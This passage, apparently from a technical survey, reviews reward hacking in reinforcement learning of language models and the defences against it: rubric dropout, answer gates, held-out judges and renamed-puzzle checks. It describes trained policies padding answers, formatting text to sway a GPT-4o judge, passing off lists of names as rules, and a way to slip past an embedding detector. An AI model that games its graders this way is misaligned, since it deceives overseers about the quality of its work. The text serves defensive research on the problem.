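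Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria before testing, so real rubrics may be harder to mark. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria. The judges' balanced accuracies ranged from 55.7 to 84.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Peng and colleagues found that the judges were also sometimes too strict, adding requirements that the criterion did not contain, such as a particular wording. This could teach a policy to use the judge's preferred phrases, but it wouldn't produce the false credit that the exploitation rate measures.

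### The self-internalization gap

A developer without a strong panel could try another measure from Mahmoud and colleagues, the self-internalization gap, which uses the policy's own probabilities. The policy first writes responses with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how likely the policy finds those same responses with and without the rubric. The gap is

$$\Delta=\ell^{\text{prompt}}-\ell^{\text{rubric}},$$

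where $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ is the average log-probability when the policy sees only the question, and $\ell^{\text{rubric}}$ is the average when it also sees the rubric. The gap is normally negative, since the responses are more likely with the rubric present. If training teaches the policy to write such responses without seeing the rubric, the gap moves towards zero.

With the strong verifier, the gap narrowed throughout training. With the weak verifier, it stopped narrowing and then widened again around the time the panel's score stopped rising. In the medical run with the 7-billion-parameter policy, the gap and the panel's score were both at their best at step 250. Across the four main runs, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.91 to 0.97.

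The researchers then used the gap to choose when to stop the three weak-verifier medical runs. The checkpoints they chose this way scored within 0.13 percentage points of the best panel score, while those with the highest training reward scored 0.45 to 1.81 points below it. The benefit was therefore small in these runs, but it could be larger in a run where quality falls more steeply.

The measure works only if responses written with the rubric remain good, as they did in both weak-verifier runs. The original medical policy scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't, so it could already produce much of the required content once it knew what the judge would look for. But the gap compares the policy with its own attempt to satisfy the rubric, so if the rubric leaves out something important, the gap can close while the answers get worse.

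### When the rubric leaves something out

A verifier can mark every criterion correctly and still reward a bad answer. Suppose a medical response meets all twelve criteria in its rubric but includes a dangerous drug dose that no criterion covers. A perfect verifier would give it full marks. Using a better verifier can reduce marking errors, but it can't penalize a fault that the rubric omits.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical policy trained with the strong verifier. The three panel models compared its responses with the original model's on 500 prompts. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they didn't. They also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

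| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Criteria that required some content or style to be present made up 90.2 percent of the rubrics' total weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or other faults made up only 8.6 percent. During training, the share of the content and style criteria that responses met, by weight, rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share for the fault-avoidance criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest gain, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer.

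Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more claims, including more false ones. Among responses to the same prompt from different checkpoints, those that met more of the content and style criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was unrelated to how many criteria they met. The policy seems to have made more false claims mainly because it made more claims overall.

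The instructions to the judges may have exaggerated the preference for the original model. Judges had to rate conciseness separately and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That standard may be sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of response that the training produced.

The effect was weaker on HealthBench, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 points. This may be because the policy's responses grew by a factor of 1.7 on HealthBench, compared with 2.8 on the other prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that HealthBench gives more weight to avoiding faults (22.5 percent). That is a less likely reason, because the weighting could affect the rubric scores but not ratings from judges who never saw the rubric, and the policy had trained on the same RubricHub rubrics in both cases.

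Using a stronger verifier still reduced the decline in quality. In the rubric-free ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. These comparisons suggest that verifier errors caused much of the decline and that the rubrics may account for much of the rest. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis doesn't prove the rubrics' role. A direct test would be to add criteria for the faults the rubrics miss and train again.

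### Missing criteria or the weighted sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the decline to the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for one serious omission by meeting several easy criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics with three random seeds. The average score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's ordinary criteria but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a held-out set of physicians' criteria about whether the response suited the user's situation.

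In one case, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One of them required that the response not bury the advice to seek care in a long answer, and no criterion in the training rubrics penalized burying it.

To test the weighted sum itself, the researchers kept the wording of every criterion but grouped related ones and gave credit for a group only if the response met all of its criteria. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Having the judge read the whole checklist and give one overall grade raised it to 36.7. Shortening the responses by 42 percent raised it only to 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the decline.

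Changing how the criteria were combined therefore recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss. The weighted sum was one cause, but most of the loss remained, so missing criteria may have been another. The fever example involves both problems, because the policy could earn points for extra advice and the rubric didn't penalize burying the urgent part. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each training step to make it harder for the policy to learn a fixed template.

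The researchers also had two judges compare the trained policies with the original model without seeing a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the original, averaged over three seeds.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (%) | GPT-5.6-luna (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing | 0.0 | 1.4 |

Both judges found that training had made medical answers worse, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' result with a different policy and different judges. In science, the judges disagreed almost completely, so a conclusion based on only one of them would be unreliable. In writing tasks, the weighted sum did not cause the same harm, and both judges nearly always preferred the trained policy. The researchers suggest that a writing policy may work extra material into the text instead of appending it, but they leave the question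 open.

Rubric training can also produce small gains that show up when judges don't see the rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) compares a policy rewarded for retrieval alone with one also rewarded using experts' rubrics. Two judges from different model families saw the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, but not the rubric. The rubric reward raised average answer quality from 0.743 to 0.755 in one setting and from 0.753 to 0.762 in another, and both judges preferred the rubric-trained version in each setting. Unlike these judges, the rubric-free judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical comparison had no reference answer.

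## Constraint checks, gates and changing criteria

A small weight doesn't protect against a flawed sub-reward when every response in a GRPO group earns the same outcome reward, as the earlier example of an all-wrong group showed. To see why, call that shared reward $o$, and let response $i$ also earn a sub-reward $s_i$ with weight $w$, for a total of $R_i=o+w s_i$. The group's mean is $o+w\bar s$ and its standard deviation is $w\,\text{std}(s)$, so the advantage is

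$$A_i=\frac{(o+w s_i)-(o+w\bar s)}{w\,\text{std}(s)}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\text{std}(s)}.$$

The weight has cancelled. If there are several sub-rewards, only the ratios between their weights still matter.

Suppose a policy writes eight wrong answers and three of them pass a citation check.

| Reward for passing | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if passed | Advantage if failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
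| 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.242 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 0.01 | 0.0038 | 0.0048 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Any weight, paid only for right answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A weight of 0.01 affects this update as much as a weight of 0.5, and both reinforce three wrong answers. Training software usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, as in the formula in *Beyond Correctness: Harmonizing Process and Outcome Rewards through RL Training* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025), but this barely reduces the effect. With a constant of 0.0001, the weight of 0.01 keeps 98 percent of its effect, and a developer would have to lower the weight to about 0.0002 to halve the advantage.

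Such groups are common on hard questions. A policy that is right on 10 percent of its attempts produces no right answer in 43 percent of its groups of eight. The same cancellation occurs on easy questions, when all eight answers are right.

### What a gate changes

The last row of the table shows a gate, which gives wrong answers zero reward. A group with only wrong answers therefore has no effect on training. In a group with some right answers, the mean reward is above zero. A wrong answer can therefore never have a positive advantage, however well it scores on the other checks. This holds for any weight, provided the sub-reward is never negative.

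The guarantee is only as good as the answer check. If that check accepts "{", the gate opens for "{" as well.

The drawback is that the policy learns nothing from questions it can't yet answer. The gated sub-reward can only rank right answers by how the policy reached them. When all the answers in a group are right, this sub-reward is the only signal, and its weight cancels again. The policy can still exploit the check in such groups, but only with responses that keep the right answer.

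### CaRR and C-GRPO

*Chaining the Evidence* tests a gate together with several constraint checks on a search agent's citations. The reward is Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR), and the training method that gates it is C-GRPO. Software generates the training questions by following links between facts and then hiding the names along the path. Before training, a language model splits each question into short statements with placeholders for the hidden entities.

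An invented question might ask for the birthplace of a teacher who edited a music journal and taught the composer of an opera from 1911. It contains four statements:

- The teacher was born in the town.
- The teacher edited a music journal.
- The teacher taught the composer.
- The composer wrote an opera that premiered in 1911.

In the first check, a judge reads the final response and notes which of the hidden entities it names. A statement remains eligible only if the response names every entity in it, but the names don't have to be the ones the question's author intended.

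Next, a program collects the text the agent retrieved from the pages it cites. The judge decides whether this text fully supports each remaining statement with the names filled in.

The last check counts only the supported statements that a program can reach from the answer by following the entities they share. Suppose the agent supports every statement except the one about who taught whom. The statement about the opera then has no connection to the town, so the score is 2 out of 4 instead of 3. Without this check, the agent could earn the extra point by citing a page about any composer with an opera from 1911.

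The program reads at most 20 cited addresses, to stop the agent from raising its reward by citing a huge number of pages. Below that limit, citing another page doesn't in itself lower the reward, because the judge reads all the cited text together. The agent can't offset the cap with better coverage, as it can with the redundancy penalty described under citation checks. The cap was probably seldom needed by the end of training, when the larger of two trained agents cited 4.3 pages on average on a subset of test questions. The experiments didn't include a run without the cap.

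The total reward for response $i$ is

$$R_i=(1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{outcome}}+\alpha\,R_{\text{outcome}}\,\hat R_{\text{rubric}},$$

where $\hat R_{\text{rubric}}$ is the share of statements that passed all three checks, divided by the highest share in the group. With $\alpha=0.3$, a right answer earns between 0.7 and 1 and a wrong one earns nothing. Because of the division, a right answer that satisfies only two of ten statements still gets the full bonus if no other response in its group satisfies more. Responses with a broken format, or that run over the limit on length or tool calls, also earn zero.

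Human reviewers checked the judge's decisions on ten of the agent's records and agreed with 97.7 percent of those about names and 95.1 percent of those about support. The records came from the larger model before reinforcement learning, so the review doesn't measure the judge's accuracy after a policy has trained against it.

### Removing the gate and the checks

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter agent with the full method and with parts of it removed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four sets of hard search questions.

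| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| Outcome reward only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| Full method | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| Without the check on names | 16.5 | 23.2 | 50.7 | 46.6 |
| Without the chain check | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| Without the gate | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

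Removing the gate hurt performance the most. The ungated agent scored below its starting point on all four sets, and below the agent trained on the outcome reward alone. *Chaining the Evidence* gives an explanation that largely matches the derivation. Early in training, many groups contained few right answers or many responses that ran too long, so some wrong answers had rewards above the group's mean. For example, a wrong answer with a full rubric score earns 0.3 without the gate, while the mean can easily be 0.2 if one of the eight responses is right and most of the others earn nothing.

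These scores measure accuracy, which is only indirect evidence of hacking. An agent can lose accuracy because it learned to exploit the checks or because the reward interfered with training in some other way. *Chaining the Evidence* reports that agents trained without the chain check learned to satisfy isolated statements with entities unrelated to the answer, but not how often they did so. Each row also appears to come from a single training run.

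Accuracy also varied with the weight $\alpha$, averaging 30.8 percent over the four sets at $\alpha=0.1$, 36.6 percent at 0.3 and 32.4 percent at 0.5. The weight cancels when all the answers in a group are right, and the gate removes the training signal from groups in which all are wrong. The weight's direct effect must therefore come from groups with both right and wrong answers, unless the differences are just chance variation between runs.

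Rewarding wrong answers isn't always harmful. An earlier method, E-GRPO, gives a wrong answer credit for the share of the true hidden entities it found. At 4 billion parameters, E-GRPO beat the outcome reward on three of the four sets but scored below C-GRPO on all four. The partial credit probably helped because E-GRPO checks names against a known list, which is harder to satisfy by accident than a judge who reads whatever pages the agent chose to cite.

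Agents trained with the outcome reward alone made fewer and fewer tool calls and tended to find an answer from the last few links of the question without verifying the rest. With C-GRPO, tool calls dropped at first and then kept rising. On a subset of BrowseComp, a 30-billion-parameter agent satisfied 5.2 of about ten statements after C-GRPO, compared with 4.0 after outcome training and 4.5 before either. Some improvement was to be expected, because C-GRPO rewarded the same kind of check. A different judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded research reports, which neither training run had included. It also scored C-GRPO higher than outcome training, by 37.5 to 34.8 for the smaller agent and 42.0 to 39.3 for the larger one.

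### Gating rewards for reasoning

*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows more directly what a gate prevents. An earlier version called the method Posterior-GRPO. The policy writes out its reasoning and then a program, which unit tests check. A separate reward model scores the reasoning from 0 to 1. The researchers trained this reward model on pairs of passages in which another model had improved one version or deliberately damaged the other by adding errors and gaps.

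The policy earns 1 for valid format. It earns another 1, plus the reasoning score, only if its program passes every test. Fan and colleagues compared this formula with two others over the first 500 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter model. One added the reasoning score for every response. The other used a soft gate, multiplying the reasoning score by the share of tests the program passed.

The hard gate did best on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and adding the score to every response did worst. In that ungated run, the reasoning reward rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while performance stagnated, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. With the gate, the reward rose gradually and stayed moderate. The gate itself may account for part of that difference, since it sets the reward to zero for every failed program.

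The soft gate doesn't prevent the cancellation described above. If none of eight programs passes all its tests but some pass a few, the reasoning scores still separate them. The format reward has no gate, so it can also influence training on such a group at full strength, though a policy that already writes valid tags can gain little more reward from it.

The reward model picked the better of two passages of reasoning about the same problem in only 62.6 percent of 219 pairs, when guessing would give 50 percent. Its scores were still useful when gated, as average accuracy on several coding benchmarks was 58.5 percent with the gated reasoning reward and 54.9 percent with outcome and format rewards. The policy also wrote 23.4 percent fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench, so it wasn't padding its reasoning.

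*PRIME* (2026) rewards a right answer only if the reasoning process is also consistent. In its experiments, this raised average accuracy from 37.1 to 41.7 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2 to 47.1 percent for a 14-billion-parameter one. An overly strict verifier is a greater danger to this design than an overly lenient one, because it withholds rewards for sound solutions, while a lenient one reduces the method to ordinary outcome training.

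A gate can also operate inside a solution. Under the default rule in *BoT-GRPO* (2026), once a verifier marks a step as wrong, every later step scores zero. Rahman and colleagues' policy learned to fail a problem and then solve an unrelated one. This rule would have blocked that trick, as long as the verifier marked the first error. It wouldn't stop a policy from padding its solution before that error.

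### Filtering responses with a PRM

Ye and colleagues use the PRM to select training responses, not to compute the reward. Their method, PROF, samples more responses from the policy than training needs and separates the right answers from the wrong ones. It ranks the right answers by their average step score and keeps the best. Among the wrong answers, one version keeps a random selection and the other keeps the lowest-scoring ones. Training then uses only the outcome reward, on roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers where possible. The ranking penalizes right answers that have a single step or too many, which guards against the two ways of exploiting a PRM described earlier.

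For comparison, the researchers trained policies on a reward that added the average PRM score to the outcome reward. The table shows average accuracy on five math benchmarks.

| Model | Outcome reward | Blended reward | PROF, random wrong answers | PROF, lowest-scoring wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
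| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

With the blended reward, responses grew uncontrollably long and filled with repetitive steps. An average can reward padding with easy steps, as the share of correct steps did in Rahman and colleagues' work. PROF kept the length under control and still worked with a much weaker PRM, with averages of 51.0 and 50.5 percent on the 7-billion-parameter model.

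The PRM was only a modest filter for bad reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, 26.3 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's right answers contained flawed reasoning, according to Claude. Discarding the half of the right answers that the PRM scored lower removed 65.9 percent of the flawed ones, compared with about 50 percent if half had been discarded at random.

Claude found flaws in 8 percent of right answers from the policy trained on outcomes alone and 6 percent from the policy trained with PROF. Outcome training alone may therefore have brought most of the improvement, although the two audits used different sets of problems. PROF also leaves some pressure to score well on the PRM, because right answers with higher PRM scores are more likely to survive and be reinforced. But every surviving right answer in a group gets the same reward, so the policy can't keep increasing its reward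 by raising its step scores.

### Penalties for known hacks

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, added penalties for two specific hacks in medical multiple-choice questions. In one, the policy states its answer in the thinking section without any reasoning. In the other, it writes its reasoning outside that section. The total reward is

$$R=1.0\,R_{\text{answer}}-0.5\,P_{\text{answer}}-0.3\,P_{\text{structure}}.$$

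$R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 when both are wrong. $P_{\text{answer}}$ is based on the similarity between an embedding of the thinking section and embeddings of phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity score passes a threshold, the penalty equals that score. $P_{\text{structure}}$ is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the thinking section.

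The researchers used REINFORCE, an older training method that subtracts an expected reward but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. That division can change how much a reward's weight affects training, so avoiding it preserved the effect of the 0.5 and 0.3 weights.

They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions and tested them on 200 questions of the same kind and 200 from another source.

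| Model and test | Hacking rate without penalties | Hacking rate with penalties | Accuracy without penalties | Accuracy with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, same source | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5, new source | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.2, same source | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2, new source | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The penalties worked for Qwen, but on new questions Llama's hacking rate rose slightly and its accuracy fell. Tarek and Beheshti attribute this to the wider medical knowledge those questions require. That could explain the lower accuracy better than it explains the extra format violations.

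The same detectors determine both the hacking rate and the penalties, so a policy that learned to evade them would appear to have stopped hacking. Evasion might not be hard, because the program represents the whole thinking section at once. A few sentences of filler around "the answer is B" would probably lower the similarity.

In a survey that served as a separate check, fifteen people compared 150 pairs of responses and chose the penalized Llama model's responses more than five times as often as the original model's. The original model had received no training on the task, so the survey can't show whether people would prefer the penalized model's responses to those of a model trained the same way without penalties.

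### Checking answers on a restated problem

A constraint check can also test whether an answer still works when an irrelevant detail changes. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles about trains in which only the final answer is graded. The model reads a description of each train's cars and a label for whether the train is eastbound, then has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

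An ordinary verifier runs the model's rule on the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the labels. A model can pass without writing a rule by listing "train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound" and so on. GPT-5 wrote a disguised version of this, a list of named cars that looked like a rule.

To catch both, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car, left colours and other properties unchanged, and ran the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but any list of names fails because those names no longer exist. The check adds little compute because the model doesn't have to answer twice.

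In tests of finished models on 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 took the shortcut on 4 puzzles and GPT-5 nano on 37 percent. GPT-5 mini took it on about 8 percent at its highest reasoning setting and never at its lowest. Models that the researchers believe had no reinforcement learning on verifiable answers never took it. The shortcut appeared mostly on the harder half of the puzzles.

Differences between finished models can have many causes, so the researchers also trained two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps. One was rewarded by the ordinary verifier and the other by the verifier that renames the trains. In the first run, the scores from the two verifiers rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the other levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

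Training with the stricter check therefore prevented the shortcut, in one run of each kind. Neither run started from a policy that had already learned the shortcut, so they don't show whether the check can remove it. To test that, an experiment could switch verifiers halfway through the first run and measure how quickly the gap closed. Recovery might be slow, because if nearly every response in a group were a list of names, those responses would fail the new check and GRPO would have little or nothing to reinforce.

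Renaming exposes only shortcuts that rely on names. A policy could instead describe each eastbound train by its full set of colours and shapes and join the descriptions with "or". That answer would pass the renaming check despite being little more than a list of the eastbound trains. Testing it on new trains would expose the shortcut, but the developer would need a source of correctly labelled ones.

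### Rubric Dropout

While the checks so far add conditions to the reward, *Rubric Dropout* changes which criteria count, on the view that a fixed rubric gives the policy a stable target. If "well organized" earns credit on every question at every step, a template that satisfies it will be rewarded every time.

At each training step, the method removes a random share of the criteria for each question, keeping at least three, and computes the usual weighted average from the rest. It scores all responses to a question on the same subset, so their scores remain comparable. It doesn't matter how the developer rescales the average, because the rescaling factor is the same for the whole group and cancels, just as the weight of a lone sub-reward does.

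To measure how bad the problem was without dropout, the researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's responses to HealthBench-Hard, whose questions and criteria were not in the training data. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent. It then declined while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points.

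The decline was much steeper on science questions, where the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 percent near step 200 to about 46 percent at step 600. Late in training, every response to these questions hit the length limit, and most consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. A constant bias in either judge could not make the two judges' scores move in opposite directions, but a bias that changed along with the policy could.

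The next table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600, when hacking was well under way.

| Model size | Medical: all criteria | Medical: 30% dropped | Medical: 50% dropped | Science: all criteria | Science: 30% dropped | Science: 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
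| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they came mainly from criteria that require substance. In science, dropping half the criteria raised the share of criteria about comparisons that the stronger judge accepted from 41.9 to 55.9 percent, while the share for criteria about examples rose only from 59.5 to 63.4 percent.

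Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were dropped, compared with 21.5 points when all were kept. The peaks were close, at 69.8 and 67.5 percent. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a much better policy than continuing to train with dropout, though a developer needs something other than the training judge to find the peak. Dropping 60 percent of the criteria gave a slightly worse medical score than dropping none.

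The 3-point medical gain is uncertain. Nearly every setting had only one run, but the researchers ran the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other scored 23.1, no better than training on all the criteria. The science gains are more convincing because they are larger and appear at every model size.

### Why dropout only slows the decline

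A short calculation suggests why. Suppose response A is 4 points above its group's average because of a single criterion, and response B is 4 points above because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If training drops each criterion with probability one-half, both are on average 2 points ahead. But A's lead is either 4 or 0, while B's is usually between 1 and 3. In general, if a response's lead on criterion $k$ is $d_k$ after weighting, and each criterion drops out with probability $f$, then

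$$\text{average lead}=(1-f)\sum_k d_k,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k d_k^2.$$

Dropout makes the reward for exploiting one criterion less reliable but doesn't reduce it relative to the reward for broad improvement. The incentive to exploit the judge remains, so dropout would probably delay or slow hacking rather than prevent it. *Rubric Dropout* presents this as an intuition because its formula leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which also changes with the subset of criteria.

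Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropout. If two criteria both ask for a step-by-step layout and each drops out half the time, a template for that layout goes unrewarded only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so the template goes unrewarded half the time. It improved on ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six combinations of subject and model size. However, the 2.8-point gain, for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, depends on comparing the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, Block Dropout scored lower than ordinary dropout, 25.1 to 26.2.

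### Rubrics that gain new criteria

Dropout can't penalize a fault that the rubric never mentions, such as the dangerous dose in the earlier example. Penalizing it requires a new criterion. *Rubric Dropout* describes a method called RIFL that appends a fixed set of negative criteria for known failures. These criteria directly address any hack the developer has already seen, but someone has to write them, and they stay the same while the policy changes.

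Shao and colleagues automated rubric writing for DR Tulu. At each step, a language model reads all the responses to a question, along with their search results and the current rubric. It writes positive criteria for strengths that the rubric doesn't yet reward, and negative ones for undesirable behaviour such as copying from sources. This model has an advantage over the policy because it can compare several responses and use everything their searches found.

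To limit the number of criteria, the system deletes any new criterion on which all responses score the same and keeps those on which scores vary most. The criteria written before training stay in place. Without the evolving criteria, average scores on three benchmarks were up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training continued. These scores measure answer quality, so they don't show how much of the gain came from suppressing hacks and how much from rewarding new content.

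The rule for deleting criteria may remove some that are still needed. If a negative criterion against copying works so well that no response copies any more, all the responses score the same on it and the system deletes it. The policy can then start copying again without a penalty until the rubric model detects it. Keeping successful negative criteria would close this gap but would require more judging.

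*Rubric Dropout* also gives some reason for caution about favouring criteria on which scores vary. It tested POW3R, which gives such criteria more weight, and the stronger judge's medical score averaged 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. The criteria that separate responses best may be the ones the policy is learning to exploit. But the difference is smaller than the gap between the two repeated dropout runs, and DR Tulu, unlike POW3R, replaces its criteria as the policy changes. No study has compared dropout, fixed negative criteria and evolving rubrics on the same task.

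### When one loophole closes

In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a rule that blocked the first exploit delayed hacking by only 10 or 20 training steps before another pattern spread. Rahman and colleagues' policies likewise went from appending solved problems to splitting or merging steps, depending on the reward formula. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that ad hoc patches are insufficient for this reason. In their account, a policy and its evaluator adapt to each other during training and often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

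That argument applies most strongly to penalties that each target one hack. Penalizing the phrase "the correct answer is" doesn't stop a model from skipping the reasoning in other ways, and an automatic rubric writer can respond only to hacks it detects in the responses it reads. But evolving rubrics repeat the search for hacks at every step, so a new hack may not go unpunished for long.

A gate blocks a whole class of exploits, because citations and reasoning earn no reward when the answer is wrong. Potential-based shaping likewise removes the reward for every kind of padding. Neither requires the developer to predict specific hacks, but each blocks only the class of exploits it covers. Under C-GRPO, a policy can still learn to pair right answers with citations that the judge accepts but that don't support the claims. If all eight responses to an easy question are right, the judge's verdicts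 alone determine the update.

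## Held-out and second verifiers

Each safeguard described so far blocks a particular class of exploits, so developers also need to detect exploits that none of them covers. They usually do this by scoring the policy with another verifier.

### Three uses of another verifier

A developer can use a second verifier to measure the policy, to decide when to stop training, or to help calculate the reward. The verifier is held-out only if its scores never enter the reward.

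The developer scores saved copies of the policy with both verifiers and looks for the point where their scores diverge, as the two judges' scores did in the *Rubric Dropout* experiments. The policy gets no reward for satisfying the held-out verifier, so training does not directly push it to exploit that verifier's flaws.

Using the second verifier to decide when to stop training puts some pressure on it, because the developer keeps the copy it scores highest. Suppose twenty copies are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will be about 1.9 points too high on average, so the developer should measure the chosen copy again on new questions. Choosing among twenty copies still applies much less pressure than training, where a run of 400 steps with 256 responses per step scores about 100,000 responses. The self-internalization gap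 from the rubric experiments also helps the developer choose a stopping point, without a second judge.

A verifier that contributes to the reward is no longer held out. It may block some exploits, but the policy is now trained to satisfy it, so a high score may mean only that the policy has learned to exploit the verifier's flaws. Checking the result requires another verifier that is not used in the reward.

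### New questions with the same judge

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a training run that appeared to succeed on questions the policy had never seen. It was one of 16 runs comparing mixtures of rewards for four language models, and the other 15 looked normal. In this run, Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA alone. GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 if it judged the response correct. GPT-4o also graded the policy on 150 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Su kept out of training.

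After about 400 steps, the share of SimpleQA responses that GPT-4o marked correct jumped from about 5 to about 95 percent. On HotpotQA, it rose from about 30 to 95 percent. Su then used a simple program to check whether each response contained the reference answer or its main words. The table gives results for a fixed sample of questions.

| Policy and questions | Judged correct (%) | Contains the reference answer (%) |
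|---|---|---|
| Before training, SimpleQA | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| After training, SimpleQA | 31.3 | 6.7 |
| After training, HotpotQA | 50.7 | 16.0 |

Su's summary describes the 6.7 percent as a share of the "correct" responses, but in the table it is a share of all responses. GPT-4o marked 47 of the 150 SimpleQA responses correct, and about 40 of those lacked the reference answer. Su doesn't explain why the judged accuracy in this sample is so far below the 95 percent in the training curve. By either figure, judged accuracy rose a lot even though the policy's knowledge had not improved.

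The policy's style had changed to include headings, bullet points, bold text and invented sections labelled "Key context". On HotpotQA, 59 percent of its responses had headings, compared with at most 22 percent in any other run. When GPT-4o graded the same SimpleQA responses five times, the total scores stayed between 32 and 34 percent, so a majority vote over repeated verdicts would not have helped.

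To test the effect of style, Su asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullets to the untrained model's SimpleQA responses without changing the answers. Their judged accuracy rose from 5.3 to 17.3 percent. This is good evidence that the judge is biased towards structured text, although the rewriting may have corrected a few answers, and Su didn't report how many rewritten responses contained the reference answer.

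Su later replaced the judge's long instructions with a five-line prompt and has not seen the problem since. This is limited evidence that the new prompt fixed it, because only one of the 16 runs had gone wrong with the old prompt. Su also uses the new prompt in both training and evaluation, so an exploit that worked on the judge would again raise both scores. The program was a much cruder verifier than GPT-4o, but it exposed the original exploit because it had different flaws, and headings have no effect on a string match.

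### Shared errors

A second judge can be as accurate as the training judge and still be a poor check on it. Suppose a developer has 1,000 bad outputs, and each judge wrongly accepts 100 of them.

| | Unrelated errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges accept | 10 | 80 |
| Only the training judge accepts | 90 | 20 |
| Share of the training judge's false acceptances that the second judge rejects | 90% | 20% |

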